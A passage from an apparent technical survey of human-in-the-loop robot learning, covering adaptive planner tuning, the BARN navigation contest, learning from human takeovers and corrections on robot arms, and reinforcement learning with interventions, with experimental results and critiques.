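The Type A takeovers alone eliminated the failures. Adding recordings from places where the planner already did well made the robot slower, probably because the person had driven more cautiously there than the planner did. But the second course contained similar passages in a different order, so it tested whether the robot could recognise familiar situations, not how it coped with unfamiliar ones.

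*APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses scores to help people who don't want to steer a robot near obstacles at all. A person watches the robot and presses a button when it drives badly, and a network learns to predict the score each set of settings would receive in each situation. The robot then loads the set with the highest predicted score, whereas APPLI picks the set whose original situation looks most similar, even if it works poorly in the new one. After a 30-minute session, APPLE averaged 75.2 seconds on its training course and 83.9 on a new one, compared with 79.8 and 86.4 for APPLI and more than 140 for the default. The lead over APPLI was not statistically significant.

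APPLE counted silence as approval, which saves the watcher effort, but a distracted watcher then approves everything the robot does. It also depended on earlier human work, because the parameter sets it chose from came from APPLI. Without a reasonably good collection to start with, it usually failed to learn.

The fourth method, APPLR, replaces the human teacher with reinforcement learning in simulation, using rewards for progress and penalties for elapsed time and for coming close to obstacles. Training took about six hours on 500 processors and covered 250 simulated courses. On 50 other simulated courses, APPLR was significantly faster than the default in 40% and slower in 8%. On a physical course it took 34.4 seconds, compared with 43.2 for APPLD and 72.8 for the default, which also failed one additional run. One of the researchers taught the robot in the APPLI and APPLE trials and gave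 the APPLD demonstration for this comparison. These experiments therefore don't show that non-experts could do the teaching, although that was a central aim.

### How APPLI returns to the default

APPLD's classifier always chooses one of the contexts it knows, however strange the place. APPLI adds the option of choosing none. Its classifier uses evidential deep learning, a technique that produces both a label and a measure of confidence. In the technique's standard form, the network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k\ge 0$ for each of $K$ known contexts. The confidence can then be written as

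$$q=\frac{\sum_k e_k}{K+\sum_k e_k}.$$

With no evidence, $q$ is 0, and it approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. With four contexts, total evidence of 16 gives a $q$ of 0.8, the threshold that Wang and colleagues chose by experiment. The robot keeps the classifier's label unless $q$ is below this threshold, in which case it changes the label to "default". To avoid constant switching, the robot uses the label that occurred most often over the last few readings.

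Suppose a robot uses the settings in the table above and votes over five readings. It crosses an open hall, passes through a narrow gap and enters a room full of display stands, unlike anything in its training. In the hall, the classifier outputs "open floor" with a confidence of 0.93, and the top speed rises to 1.91 metres per second. At the gap, the label becomes "narrow passage" at 0.88. After three such readings the vote changes, the robot slows to 0.26 metres per second, and the planner starts comparing 572 pairs of speed and turning rate. Among the display stands, "narrow passage" is still the best match, but only at 0.55. Three readings later, the robot loads the default, with a top speed of 0.50 metres per second and 30 centimetres of padding.

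When the robot falls back to human tuning, it keeps driving with parameters that a designer chose earlier, somewhere else, to work tolerably in most places. Nobody retunes them at that point, and the robot does not stop or call for help, so the fallback saves human labour only if those parameters work in the new room.

Wang and colleagues tested the fallback on 300 simulated courses, ranging from fairly open to very cluttered. They ran the default and six versions of APPLI on each course 12 times, 25,200 trials in all. The version with all four takeovers and the confidence test was significantly faster than the default on 44% of courses and slower on 3%, no more than chance would produce. With only the two Type A takeovers, it was faster on 6% and slower on 4%. Most of the benefit in simulation therefore came from the optional takeovers, which an inattentive supervisor would probably not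 have made.

With the confidence test switched off, the Type A version became significantly slower on 53% of courses because it had to use settings for narrow passages everywhere. The version with all four takeovers performed about as well as before, which Wang and colleagues explain by saying that its classifier was confident most of the time. If so, the robot seldom used the fallback on these 300 unfamiliar courses, and it did well mainly because the learned settings suited them. The experiment shows that the fallback helps when the robot has few settings to choose from, but it doesn't show that the confidence test reliably detects unfamiliar places.

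### A cycle through four courses

Xiao and colleagues also combined the four methods. A robot starts with a policy from simulation, goes from place to place, and learns from whatever help people give when it performs badly. Simulated training then merges what it has learned into one policy for the next round. They tried one such cycle (times in seconds):

| Course | Time on arrival | Human help | Time afterwards |
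|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fairly open | 4.4 | None | – |
| 2, narrow gap | 18.6 | Demonstration | 12.5 |
| 3, narrow corridor | 38.1 | Takeover | 37.0 |
| 4, obstacle field | 88.8 | Scores | 76.4 |

The merged policy took 81.6 seconds on the fourth course, slower than the policy with human scores for that course but much faster than the original simulation policy, which had taken 103.4 seconds. Its average over the simulated courses barely changed, from 24.7 to 24.0 seconds.

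Xiao and colleagues expected robots to need help less often as such cycles continued. In this trial, people helped on three of the four courses, and the takeover on the third produced no statistically significant gain. One cycle is too short to show a trend, and each course was harder than the last.

### Newer ways to choose settings

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Tune Like an Expert* that planners that learn their settings in simulation through reinforcement learning often fail in real use because the simulations vary too little. In their system, a language model that can interpret images reasons about the scene, and a second network turns the resulting description into settings like those an expert would choose.

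Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the APPL family in a similar direction with *APPLV*. They trained a network, already pretrained on images and text, to output planner settings from a top-down picture of the obstacles, route and robot. Each prediction takes about 0.4 seconds, which would be slow for steering through a tight gap, but the planner can keep driving with the old settings in the meantime.

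The experiments compared APPLV with APPLR and with rules that a robotics expert had written by hand, such as which settings to use at a given corridor width. Each method had 24 runs across two physical courses and four planners. APPLV completed 15, the expert's rules 6 and APPLR 1. APPLR had outperformed default settings in 2021, but it did worse than the expert's rules on these harder courses. APPLV also relied on the expert, since part of its training data came from those rules.

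The choice of planner mattered as much as the learning. APPLV completed all 12 runs with two of the planners but only 3 of 12 with DWA and another older planner, TEB. DWA and TEB rely heavily on a map that can be distorted by small errors in the robot's estimated position. The padding around obstacles may then block the route.

The simulated runs also show that a planner's settings can make it less safe. Lu and colleagues first trained their network to copy good settings and then improved it with reinforcement learning. With the TEB planner, the second stage cut the average time from 17.6 to 12.5 seconds and time-outs from 9.2% to 0.7% of runs, but collisions rose from 0.8% to 8.9%, and the success rate hardly changed. Both stages used the same planner, so using a conventional planner did not by itself prevent collisions.

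### The BARN challenge

The simulated courses in these studies come from the Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN), which has also been the basis of a yearly contest at the robotics conference ICRA since 2022. Teams qualify in simulation and then program identical Jackal robots to cross three courses built from cardboard boxes, with only a few centimetres to spare. After the first contest, *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) called the problem far from solved. In their 2023 report of the same title, the organisers saw progress towards systems that work in many courses without adjustment.

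The physical finals still involved a lot of tuning by hand. In 2024, each team had 20 minutes to set up its system on each finished course before the timed runs. The organisers had hoped to let distant teams take part remotely, but Xiao and colleagues (2024) considered this impractical because somebody would have had to tune every remote system for every course.

The 2024 winner was also a counterexample to the argument for limiting learning to settings. Its network produced speed and turning commands directly. The team trained it by behaviour cloning on the previous year's winning planner, with noise added to the demonstrations. The robot completed all ten runs on the first two courses but failed all five on the hardest. For the physical courses, the team supplemented the learned policy with a conventional safety check that could slow, turn or reverse the robot.

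For the 2025 contest, the organisers banned tuning on the first course. Three of the four teams then failed all five of their runs, so the organisers and teams agreed to allow it again. On the other two courses, each team began with one "cold trial" before any tuning, and only one of those eight trials succeeded, according to Xiao and colleagues' report. One team found that the padding around obstacles was among its most critical settings, because too little risked collisions and too much left the robot with no way forward.

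The courses in June 2026 were harder still. Xiao and colleagues report one success in 12 cold trials at that year's contest. In the timed sessions that followed, when teams could adjust their systems, the robots succeeded in 16 of the 60 runs the rules allowed. Not all of the difference is due to tuning, because the teams had by then seen the course, and most runs were unsuccessful even with experts on site. The winning team scored 0.4975 out of 0.5 in simulation, but its robot completed only seven of nine counted physical runs and took about five times as long as it did with a person steering.

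None of the 2026 finalists used machine learning. Xiao and colleagues say conventional planners succeeded partly because they are robust and easy to tune and debug. They also acknowledge that learning may offer more where a robot must interpret images, cross rough ground or move among people. In this contest, though, the manual tuning that APPL was meant to remove now helps make a system competitive.

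Tuning also depended on a working connection. Wireless interference in Vienna sometimes prevented teams from adjusting settings remotely or even giving the robot a goal. The runner-up had no connection for most of its session on the third course and completed no runs there.

### When the default is wrong too

A cold trial closely resembles APPLI's fallback because the robot enters a new place with settings that an expert chose somewhere else. This worked in 2 of 20 cold trials in 2025 and 2026. Most buildings have far more room than the BARN courses, so a default would probably do better in an ordinary corridor. But settings that a person chose can still be unsafe in a place that person never saw. APPLI's own default had failed at two spots on its first course, which is why the robot needed Type A takeovers there. If the robot meets an equally tight passage that looks different, the confidence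 test may correctly classify the place as unfamiliar and load the settings that failed before.

Some failures of default settings are more serious than others. A robot with wide padding and a low top speed will often get stuck, which wastes time and eventually requires a person to step in. Where there are thin or low obstacles that its laser misses, the same settings can lead to a collision.

The confidence test can also be wrong. APPLI's classifier trains only on recordings of takeovers, with no examples labelled "unfamiliar". Whether its confidence falls in an unfamiliar place depends on how the network generalises. For example, a corridor with glass walls may produce laser readings similar to those from open floor. If the classifier labels it "open floor" with a confidence of 0.9, the robot loads a top speed nearly four times the default, and the planner's own obstacle check relies on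 the same misleading readings. Wang and colleagues measured travel times but not how often the classifier was confident and wrong, so the frequency of such errors is unknown.

These errors also differ in severity. Using the narrow-passage settings in an open hall wastes a minute, while using the open-floor settings among obstacles can cause a crash. APPLI applies the same threshold to both settings. A stricter threshold for the fast settings would reduce the more dangerous error, but the robot would then fall back on the default in more places, including some where an expert still has to retune it.

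## Manipulation experiments: learning from human takeovers

In the APPL experiments, a takeover changed a few planner settings. A robot arm that folds towels usually has no such planner, so its policy has to learn the movements themselves. Researchers have therefore tried training arms on recordings of takeovers, mostly by behaviour cloning. The amount of later work a takeover saves depends largely on which parts of the recording are used for training and on what the person does while in control.

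### Which steps to train on

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) proposed training only on the stretches that a person controlled. They tested this on weaving between parked cars, both in simulation and with a real car facing simulated obstacles. The policy started from 10,000 recorded driver actions, and each of five rounds added at most 2,000 more. In simulation, collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily than with DAgger or plain cloning.

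Small errors are tolerable in driving because many steering angles keep a car on the road. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that robot arms often face bottlenecks, such as pushing a pod into a coffee machine, where only a narrow range of movements works. People tend to take over just before a bottleneck and hand control back after it. If developers discard the robot's own steps, as in HG-DAgger, the retrained arm may approach the bottleneck differently and reach a position that nobody has corrected. Intervention-weighted regression keeps the robot's steps in training to prevent this.

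The experiment used two simulated tasks, threading a rod through a ring and loading a coffee machine. After 30 demonstrations, operators either recorded more demonstrations or made three rounds of takeovers, with about the same number of human-controlled steps. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Task | First 30 demonstrations | Extra demonstrations | HG-DAgger | Intervention-weighted regression |
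|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threading | 58.0 | 76.7 | 75.3 | 87.3 |
| Coffee machine | 52.0 | 64.9 | 69.6 | 87.5 |

On the threading task, HG-DAgger's takeovers were no better than extra demonstrations. But when Mandlekar and colleagues applied the weighted method to the same takeovers, success rose to 87.3%, showing that HG-DAgger had not made full use of them.

Even so, some of the robot's steps are bad examples. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) built Sirius, which sorts recorded steps into four classes: demonstrations, takeovers, ordinary robot steps, and robot steps just before a takeover. The last class covers 15 actions, or about two seconds, because their operator took that long on average to react to a mistake. The robot was probably already going wrong during those two seconds, and a policy that copied them would learn the mistake.

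Sirius multiplies the training loss for each step in class $c$ by a weight

$$w(c)=\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)},$$

where $P(c)$ is the class's share of the recorded data and $P^*(c)$ is the share it should have in training. Takeovers get half of the training, the steps before them get none, demonstrations keep their original share, and ordinary robot steps get the rest. Suppose the data consist of 20% demonstrations, 10% takeovers, 5% steps before takeovers and 65% ordinary robot steps. The weights are then 1 for demonstrations, 5 for takeovers, 0 for the steps before them and about 0.46 for ordinary robot steps.

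Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut and hanging a tool, and two tasks with a real arm, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. They started with 30 to 80 demonstrations per task and ran three rounds of takeovers. They then ran 32 unaided trials of each real-world policy. Sirius improved success over the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm, but only one operator supplied the takeovers for each task.

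The Sirius experiments also tested how much of the recorded data the system needed. On the nut task, a policy trained on only the 500 runs with the most takeovers, out of more than 3,000 recorded, did at least as well as one trained on all of them. Routine successes apparently add little, and they make up a growing share of the recorded data as a robot improves.

### Training while the robot works

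In these experiments, the policy improved in separate rounds of data collection and training. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) introduced TIDE, which trains the policy while the robot continues to work. The robot receives an updated policy after every five successful episodes and switches to it only between episodes.

TIDE also labels each action sequence "human" or "policy", depending on who produced it. The policy plans 50 actions at a time, and a recorded sequence gets a label only if all 50 actions came from the same source. TIDE leaves mixed sequences out of training. At 30 actions per second, a takeover shorter than about 1.7 seconds therefore produces no human sequence. The label is an extra input to the network, which lets it learn from the robot's own actions while keeping them distinct from the person's. When the robot works alone, TIDE always sets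 the label to "human".

The tests used two robot arms and four tasks: inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, folding a towel, putting a towel on a hanger and packing a chain into a box. Each session took less than an hour, including training. Gu and colleagues then ran every policy 20 times per task without help. TIDE made more progress on all four tasks than the starting policy or a policy trained on a matching amount of new demonstrations. On the bit task, it reached 80.0% of the milestones, compared with 65.0% without the labels and 67.5% when it used only the human sequences from the session.

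Gu and colleagues used another baseline to test whether updating the policy during the session helps. They kept the starting policy fixed while they collected takeovers for the same length of time, then trained it with the same method and number of updates. TIDE's progress was equal on two tasks and higher on the other two. It completed the same number of bit insertions, one more run on each towel task and two more on the chain task, or four more in 80 runs. Chance could easily produce that difference, and Gu and colleagues call the two methods comparable. TIDE makes the improvement available sooner, but the experiment doesn't show that the final policy is better.

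TIDE discarded every supervised episode that did not succeed, including those that timed out and those the operator could not rescue. This keeps some bad actions out of the training data, but it may also remove the most difficult situations. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this filtering may bias the data.

### Backing up before correcting

When a robot arm has pushed a hanger against a shirt collar and crumpled the fabric, a person who takes over can try to force the hanger in from there or pull it back and start the insertion again. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) told operators always to back up first, returning the arm to a familiar position, and then to complete the current step and end the episode. Without this instruction, operators in a simulated task spent three to ten times as many frames pushing forward as backing up. With it, the ratio was between one and two.

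Backing up is often easier to learn than the step itself, because many starting positions will do but few final ones count as success. A policy that can back up can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of success within $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p=0.5$, allowing three independent attempts raises the chance of success from 50% to 87.5%. The gain is smaller if the policy keeps making the same mistake, and there is none if the first failure breaks something.

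Hu and colleagues tested RaC on two real robot arms that hung shirts, sealed airtight containers and packed burgers into takeaway boxes, with 60 trials per task. After training on five hours of data, the policy hung the shirt in 78.3% of trials. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75.0% on a similar task with 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues estimate at roughly 89 hours of data. RaC needed far less data, and the two success rates are statistically indistinguishable because the 95% confidence interval for RaC runs from about 66% to 87%.

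The two systems used different robots, so Hu and colleagues also compared methods on their own robots. Training on demonstrations alone required at least twice as much data to match RaC's shirt-hanging performance, and RaC consistently did better than HG-DAgger. But the data budgets excluded successful runs that an operator only watched, so RaC took more human time than the five hours suggest. In simulation, RaC's successful runs also took longer than those of competing policies, because backing up and retrying takes time.

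### Taking over a robot hand

A takeover can itself cause a failure. If a robot hand is holding a drill while the operator's own hand is open, a system that immediately copies the operator's pose will open the robot's fingers and drop the drill. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, call this a gesture jump. Their system, HandITL, copies only how the operator's hand moves after the takeover. In simplified form, the target for a robot finger is

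$$r(t)=r(t_0)+\big[h(t)-h(t_0)\big],$$

where $t_0$ is the moment of takeover, $r$ is the robot finger's position and $h$ is the operator's, scaled to the robot hand. At $t_0$ the bracket is zero, so the robot hand keeps its grip. The full method also helps the fingers form a firm pinch and keeps them from colliding.

Li and colleagues compared takeover methods while the robot held a drill or a bread clip, testing each method 30 times per object. Copying the operator's pose directly often made the hand drop the object or release the drill's trigger. HandITL reduced the average jump with the bread clip by 99.8% and kept the grip in nearly every takeover.

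They then tested how well operators worked after taking over. In ten trials of picking up and placing small parts, the mean time fell from 52.9 seconds with direct copying to 42.8 seconds with HandITL, and failed grasps fell from eight to one. HandITL was less reliable at operating the drill's trigger, succeeding in eight of ten trials, while direct copying succeeded in all ten. Operators sometimes needed a moment to adjust to the slightly different finger mapping.

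HandITL also has a copilot mode, in which the policy continues to control the robot and the person adds small adjustments to its movements. This avoids a full takeover when the arm is only slightly off course.

### Correcting a movement in advance

Most takeovers begin only after the robot has started to go wrong. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) introduces PHIL, which lets the operator see the robot's next movement beforehand. A headset shows the gripper's predicted path for the next 1.5 seconds over the real table and updates it every half second. If the path misses the carrot the robot should pick up, the operator can take over before the arm gets there. The policy keeps predicting during the takeover, and the operator hands back control once the predicted path looks right.

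Each such takeover produces pairs of action sequences that start at the same moment: the one the policy predicted, $A^-$, and the one the robot carried out instead, $A^+$. If $\ell(A)$ is the policy's ordinary copying loss on a sequence, PHIL adds the preference loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(A^-)-\ell(A^+)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the policy comes to favour the correction over its earlier prediction, so training also uses the movement the person rejected.

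Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer. Each retrained policy learned from five correction episodes and was then tested in 25 unaided runs. With a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, PHIL's average success rate was 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With X-VLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model, the rates were 76.9% for PHIL and 57.8% for HG-DAgger.

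PHIL differs from HG-DAgger both in when people correct the robot and in how the policy learns from the corrections. To separate these effects, Jiang and colleagues trained diffusion policies on ordinary takeovers ("late"), on takeovers with the preview ("early"), and on a mixture of three late and two early episodes. They did this with the smallest sets of demonstrations, and the success rates in per cent were:

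| Task | Copying: late | Copying: early | Copying: mixed | Preference: late | Preference: early | Preference: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 56 | 56 | 60 | 48 | 56 | 16 |
| Towel | 48 | 40 | 52 | 36 | 68 | 20 |
| Carrot | 24 | 28 | 36 | 24 | 52 | 0 |
| Lemon | 20 | 36 | 60 | 16 | 40 | 12 |
| Average | 37 | 40 | 52 | 31 | 54 | 12 |

Early correction made little difference to copying on average. It helped the preference method much more, but copying the mixed data did almost as well as the preference method did with early corrections. The preference method did very badly on mixed data, which could be a serious weakness because some takeovers in everyday use will come late even with a preview.

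Early correction also reduced unnecessary backing up. Policies that had copied late corrections backed up when nothing was wrong 214 times in 120 successful runs, compared with 21 times for policies that had copied early corrections. RaC deliberately adds recovery movements to the training data, and these results suggest that a policy may learn such movements without learning when to use them. Removing them all may still be a mistake, since copying worked best when the data included both early and late corrections.

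### Corrections compared with extra demonstrations

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison of corrections and new demonstrations over equal time. They trained a policy on 20 hours of demonstrations of three two-handed tasks: unscrewing an assembly with a drill, unscrewing one by hand, and picking up and placing small parts. They then added either one hour of new demonstrations or one hour of corrections, with identical training schedules, and evaluated each policy over ten runs. The corrections led to scores 19% higher on average. New demonstrations brought only marginal gains, as did further training on the old data. Copilot corrections generally worked better than full takeovers.

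The operator steered for only part of the hour of corrections, because the policy worked alone for some of it. In TIDE's bit-insertion session, the operator steered for an even smaller share of the time. The 41 successful episodes lasted 21.6 minutes, but the person controlled the robot for only 1,432 of 38,839 frames, or about 48 seconds. The demonstrations in the comparison contained a similar amount of data, but a person had to steer throughout. Corrections were therefore far more useful per minute of steering, but their advantage per minute of attention was smaller because somebody had to watch the robot the rest of the time.

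Mandlekar and colleagues matched only the number of human-controlled steps, so they did not count the time operators spent watching. By that measure, HG-DAgger tied with extra demonstrations on the threading task, and it would probably have done worse if watching time had been included.

Jiang and colleagues' results with X-VLA allow a comparison by number of episodes. The table shows success in per cent after 10 demonstrations, after 30, and after 10 demonstrations plus five correction episodes:

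| Task | 10 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations | 10 plus 5 corrections, HG-DAgger | 10 plus 5 corrections, PHIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towel | 32 | 60 | 32 | 64 |
| Carrot | 40 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Lemon | 0 | 0 | 68 | 92 |

With PHIL, five corrections did at least as well as 20 extra demonstrations on every task. Corrections can help most in cases like the lemon task, where the policy already completed a third to a half of the stages on average. More demonstrations did not get it through the whole task, but a few corrections usually did. On the towel task, however, HG-DAgger gained nothing from the corrections, while 20 more demonstrations nearly doubled the success rate.

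Corrections also take longer to collect as the robot improves. If a policy fails in one of every ten runs and each run lasts two minutes, an operator watches for about 20 minutes per failure. At one failure in 100 runs, the wait is more than three hours. Developers can shorten it by starting the robot in situations where they know it is likely to fail.

### What a falling intervention rate measures

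With Sirius, the share of steps that a person controlled fell from round to round. On the nut task, takeovers also became rarer and shorter. These results measure how much the person steered, not how often the robot would succeed alone. The person and robot together completed every task from the beginning, because the person stepped in whenever necessary. Liu and colleagues therefore measured unaided success separately, as did *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), which tested a multi-task version of Sirius.

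If a person takes over for 20 of the 1,000 steps in every run to insert a part, the intervention rate is only 2% of steps, yet the robot might never complete the task unaided. In TIDE's bit-insertion session, the person controlled 3.69% of the frames in successful episodes. The final policy reached 32 of 40 milestones (80.0%) on its own over 20 runs. Each run had two milestones, picking up the bit and inserting it, so the robot completed between 12 and 16 runs and failed at least a fifth of them.

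The rate can also fall without the policy improving. An operator may come to trust the robot more, grow tired or learn which small errors it will correct by itself. Gu and colleagues caution that they cannot tell how much of the decline they observed came from learning rather than other changes during the session. They also measured the decline only in the episodes they kept.

The takeover procedure also affects the intervention rate. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system that detects failures automatically and rewinds the robot before a person takes over. Over three rounds, its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA's rate started higher, because rewinding meant it needed more human control in the first round.

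A low intervention rate does not necessarily free the operator for other work. Sirius is human-gated, so each robot still needs its own supervisor even if that person almost never intervenes.

### Corrections without the robot

Supervised runs are slow partly because the robot has to carry them out. In *HIL-UMI*, Han, Zeng and colleagues (September 2026) tried to collect policy-specific data without a robot. A person performs the task with a handheld gripper fitted with a camera, while the current policy predicts what it would do from the same images. The software samples ten predictions and compares them with the person's movement. If they differ too much, the person records a demonstration from that point to the end of the current subtask. A second model estimates how much each movement advances the task, and training favours the movements with higher estimates.

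Han and colleagues tested the resulting policies on a real arm, with ten trials for each of four tasks: folding a towel, clearing a table, stacking cubes and stamping a marked box. With the same number of new frames, ordinary handheld demonstrations brought little improvement, while HIL-UMI's scores rose over the three rounds. Its cube-stacking score went from 84 to the maximum of 100.

On the table-clearing task, HIL-UMI scored about five points higher than HG-DAgger and took 73 milliseconds of collection time per recorded frame, compared with 413 for HG-DAgger. Collecting the 12,000 frames budgeted for one round would therefore take about 15 minutes with HIL-UMI and 83 with HG-DAgger. Ordinary demonstrations would take about 8 minutes, so checking the policy's predictions adds time, but much less than running the robot.

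The small lead in score does not show that handheld corrections are better than corrections on the robot. HIL-UMI also had the progress model and performed significantly worse without it. Ten trials on one task are too few to establish a five-point difference.

The policy never acts during handheld collection. The software can detect that the policy would move the wrong way from a position the person has reached, but not where that movement would lead. If the robot would have knocked over a cup and then reached for where the cup had stood, the recording shows only the upright cup. The person could stage the accident, but Hu and colleagues warn that staged failures may not resemble those a policy causes. Handheld collection can reduce the time people spend supervising a robot, but finding the real failures still requires running the policy on the robot or in a realistic simulation.

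## Manipulation experiments: takeovers combined with reinforcement learning

A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision prevents the crash, but a policy that copies the takeover learns to brake at the last moment instead of slowing down earlier. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to argue that interactive imitation learning depends too much on the quality of people's corrections. The problem is milder for robot arms. People who steer an arm with a joystick or headset are often slower and clumsier than the arm could be, and a policy that copies them tends to be slow and clumsy too.

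A robot can outperform the person it learns from, since a robot using APPLD drove faster than its demonstrator. But an imitation loss only measures the distance from what the person did, so it cannot favour a quicker or safer movement that the person never made. Reinforcement learning can favour such a movement because its reward depends on results.

### Rewards and values

A reward is a number attached to each step of a run. Suppose every step costs one point until the robot finishes the task. The total for the run, called the return, is then higher the sooner the robot finishes. A value function estimates the return still to come from a state $s$ if policy $\pi$ stays in control:

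$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge t} r_k\;\Big|\;s_t=s\Big].$$

A second function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, estimates the return if the robot takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The difference, $Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, is the action's advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

These estimates matter because a failure often appears long after the mistake that caused it. In its announcement of the $\pi^*_{0.6}$ model (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. If the robot grasps it at a bad angle, the problem appears only when the robot tries to insert it. A good value function drops at the grasp, so training can discourage the bad grasp as well as the failed insertion.

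Practice on a physical robot is slow, so researchers want to reuse everything they have recorded. Off-policy learning lets them do this by improving one policy with actions from other sources, such as older policies or people who took over.

### A takeover as a penalty

RLIF derives its reward from takeovers. The step just before a person takes over gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the highest-scoring policy is the one that people interrupt least. Nobody has to write a reward function for the task. The person also doesn't have to control the robot well, as long as they can recognise when it is in trouble, which is often easier than correcting the problem.

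Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation with programs of different skill in the role of the person. The table shows scores for turning a pen with a robot hand, on a scale where 100 matches a reference expert:

| Skill of the corrector | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| About 40% | 60 | 81 | 34 |
| About 10% | 29 | 64 | 28 |

With the weakest corrector, RLIF scored more than twice as high as HG-DAgger. This benefit came from the timing of the takeovers, since it disappeared when they came at random moments (last column). In the other runs, a separate value function triggered the takeovers. It could be much better than the corrector, so even a weak corrector could take over at well-chosen moments.

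The theory behind RLIF has the same structure. Let $V^*$ be the expected return of the best possible policy, $V^{\text{judge}}$ that of the behaviour the person has in mind when deciding whether to step in, and $V^{\text{hands}}$ that of the behaviour the person can actually carry out. Under the paper's assumptions, the learned policy falls short of $V^*$ by at most

$$\min\{V^*-V^{\text{judge}},\;V^*-V^{\text{hands}}\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

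Here $\delta$ is how much worse the robot's action must look before the person steps in, $\epsilon$ measures how often the policy departs from the two reference behaviours, and $\gamma$ is the weight on later rewards. The matching bound for DAgger contains only the second shortfall, which depends on how well the person steers the robot. RLIF can therefore overcome poor steering, but it is still limited by the person's judgement of when to step in.

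With a real person supervising a real arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance. It succeeded every time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets. It reached 95% success on a cloth-unfolding task after seven rounds.

Like APPLE, RLIF treats a distracted supervisor's lack of response as approval. If a supervisor interrupts harmless but unfamiliar movements, the robot will learn to avoid them.

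### HIL-SERL: two stores of experience

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the outcome of the task instead. Their system, HIL-SERL, keeps two data buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 recordings of a person doing the task. The second buffer stores the robot's own steps as it practises. Steps from a human takeover go into both. Each training batch draws equally from the two buffers, so at least half of it is human data, however long the robot practises alone.

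A classifier detects success from camera images and gives a reward only when the task is complete. To train it, operators typically collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else, which takes around five minutes. The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate on test data, and operators add examples if it makes mistakes that matter.

People step in when the arm is heading for a position it cannot recover from, or when it keeps repeating a behavior that would take a long time to unlearn. They intervene often at first and less as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task. The value function would then overestimate the awkward positions the robot had reached, because the person had succeeded from them.

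These were some of the results in 2024, compared with behaviour cloning on the same amount of human data:

| Task | Training (hours) | Cloning, success (%) | HIL-SERL, success (%) | Cloning, time (s) | HIL-SERL, time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 100 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26 | 100 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 2 | 41 | 100 | 20.3 | 8.8 |
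| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2 | 100 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Average of all tasks | – | 49.7 | 100 | 9.6 | 5.4 |

The shorter times are the clearest sign that the robot improved beyond copying. In another task, the arm used a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower. Nobody can correct a whip in flight, so the robot learned from only 30 demonstrations and its own attempts. Its success rate still reached 100%, compared with 8% with cloning.

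Another laboratory could not reproduce scores like these on its own tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, adapted the public HIL-SERL code to their robot and tested it on five tasks, including gear assembly and cable routing. HIL-SERL succeeded in 0 to 16.7% of attempts, depending on the task. HG-DAgger, which learns only by imitation, did better on every task where HIL-SERL succeeded at all, and reached 86.7% on the easiest. The new method, ReF-HIL, reached 91.7 to 100%. Its developers had more reason to tune their own system than the older ones, and they repeated the tests but not the training. Still, the results suggest that HIL-SERL's perfect scores depended on details of the original set-up.

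ReF-HIL learns which actions resemble those a person has taken in a similar state. Training pulls the policy back towards human behaviour only when it strays outside this set of actions, and otherwise leaves it free to follow the value estimates. When Luo, Wang and colleagues also penalised departures from the human example within the set, success on cable routing after about 70 minutes was 45%, compared with 90% without the added penalty. This directly tests the idea that copying holds a robot back, though with only one training run per condition. On gear assembly, removing even the looser restriction raised success from 95% to 100%.

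### How RECAP trained $\pi^*_{0.6}$

The systems above train a small network for each task. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, applied reinforcement learning to a large vision-language-action model at Physical Intelligence. Their method, RECAP, begins with a model and a value function that have both trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. For a new task it continues as follows:

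1. Train the model on demonstrations of the task.
2. Let the robot attempt the task many times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
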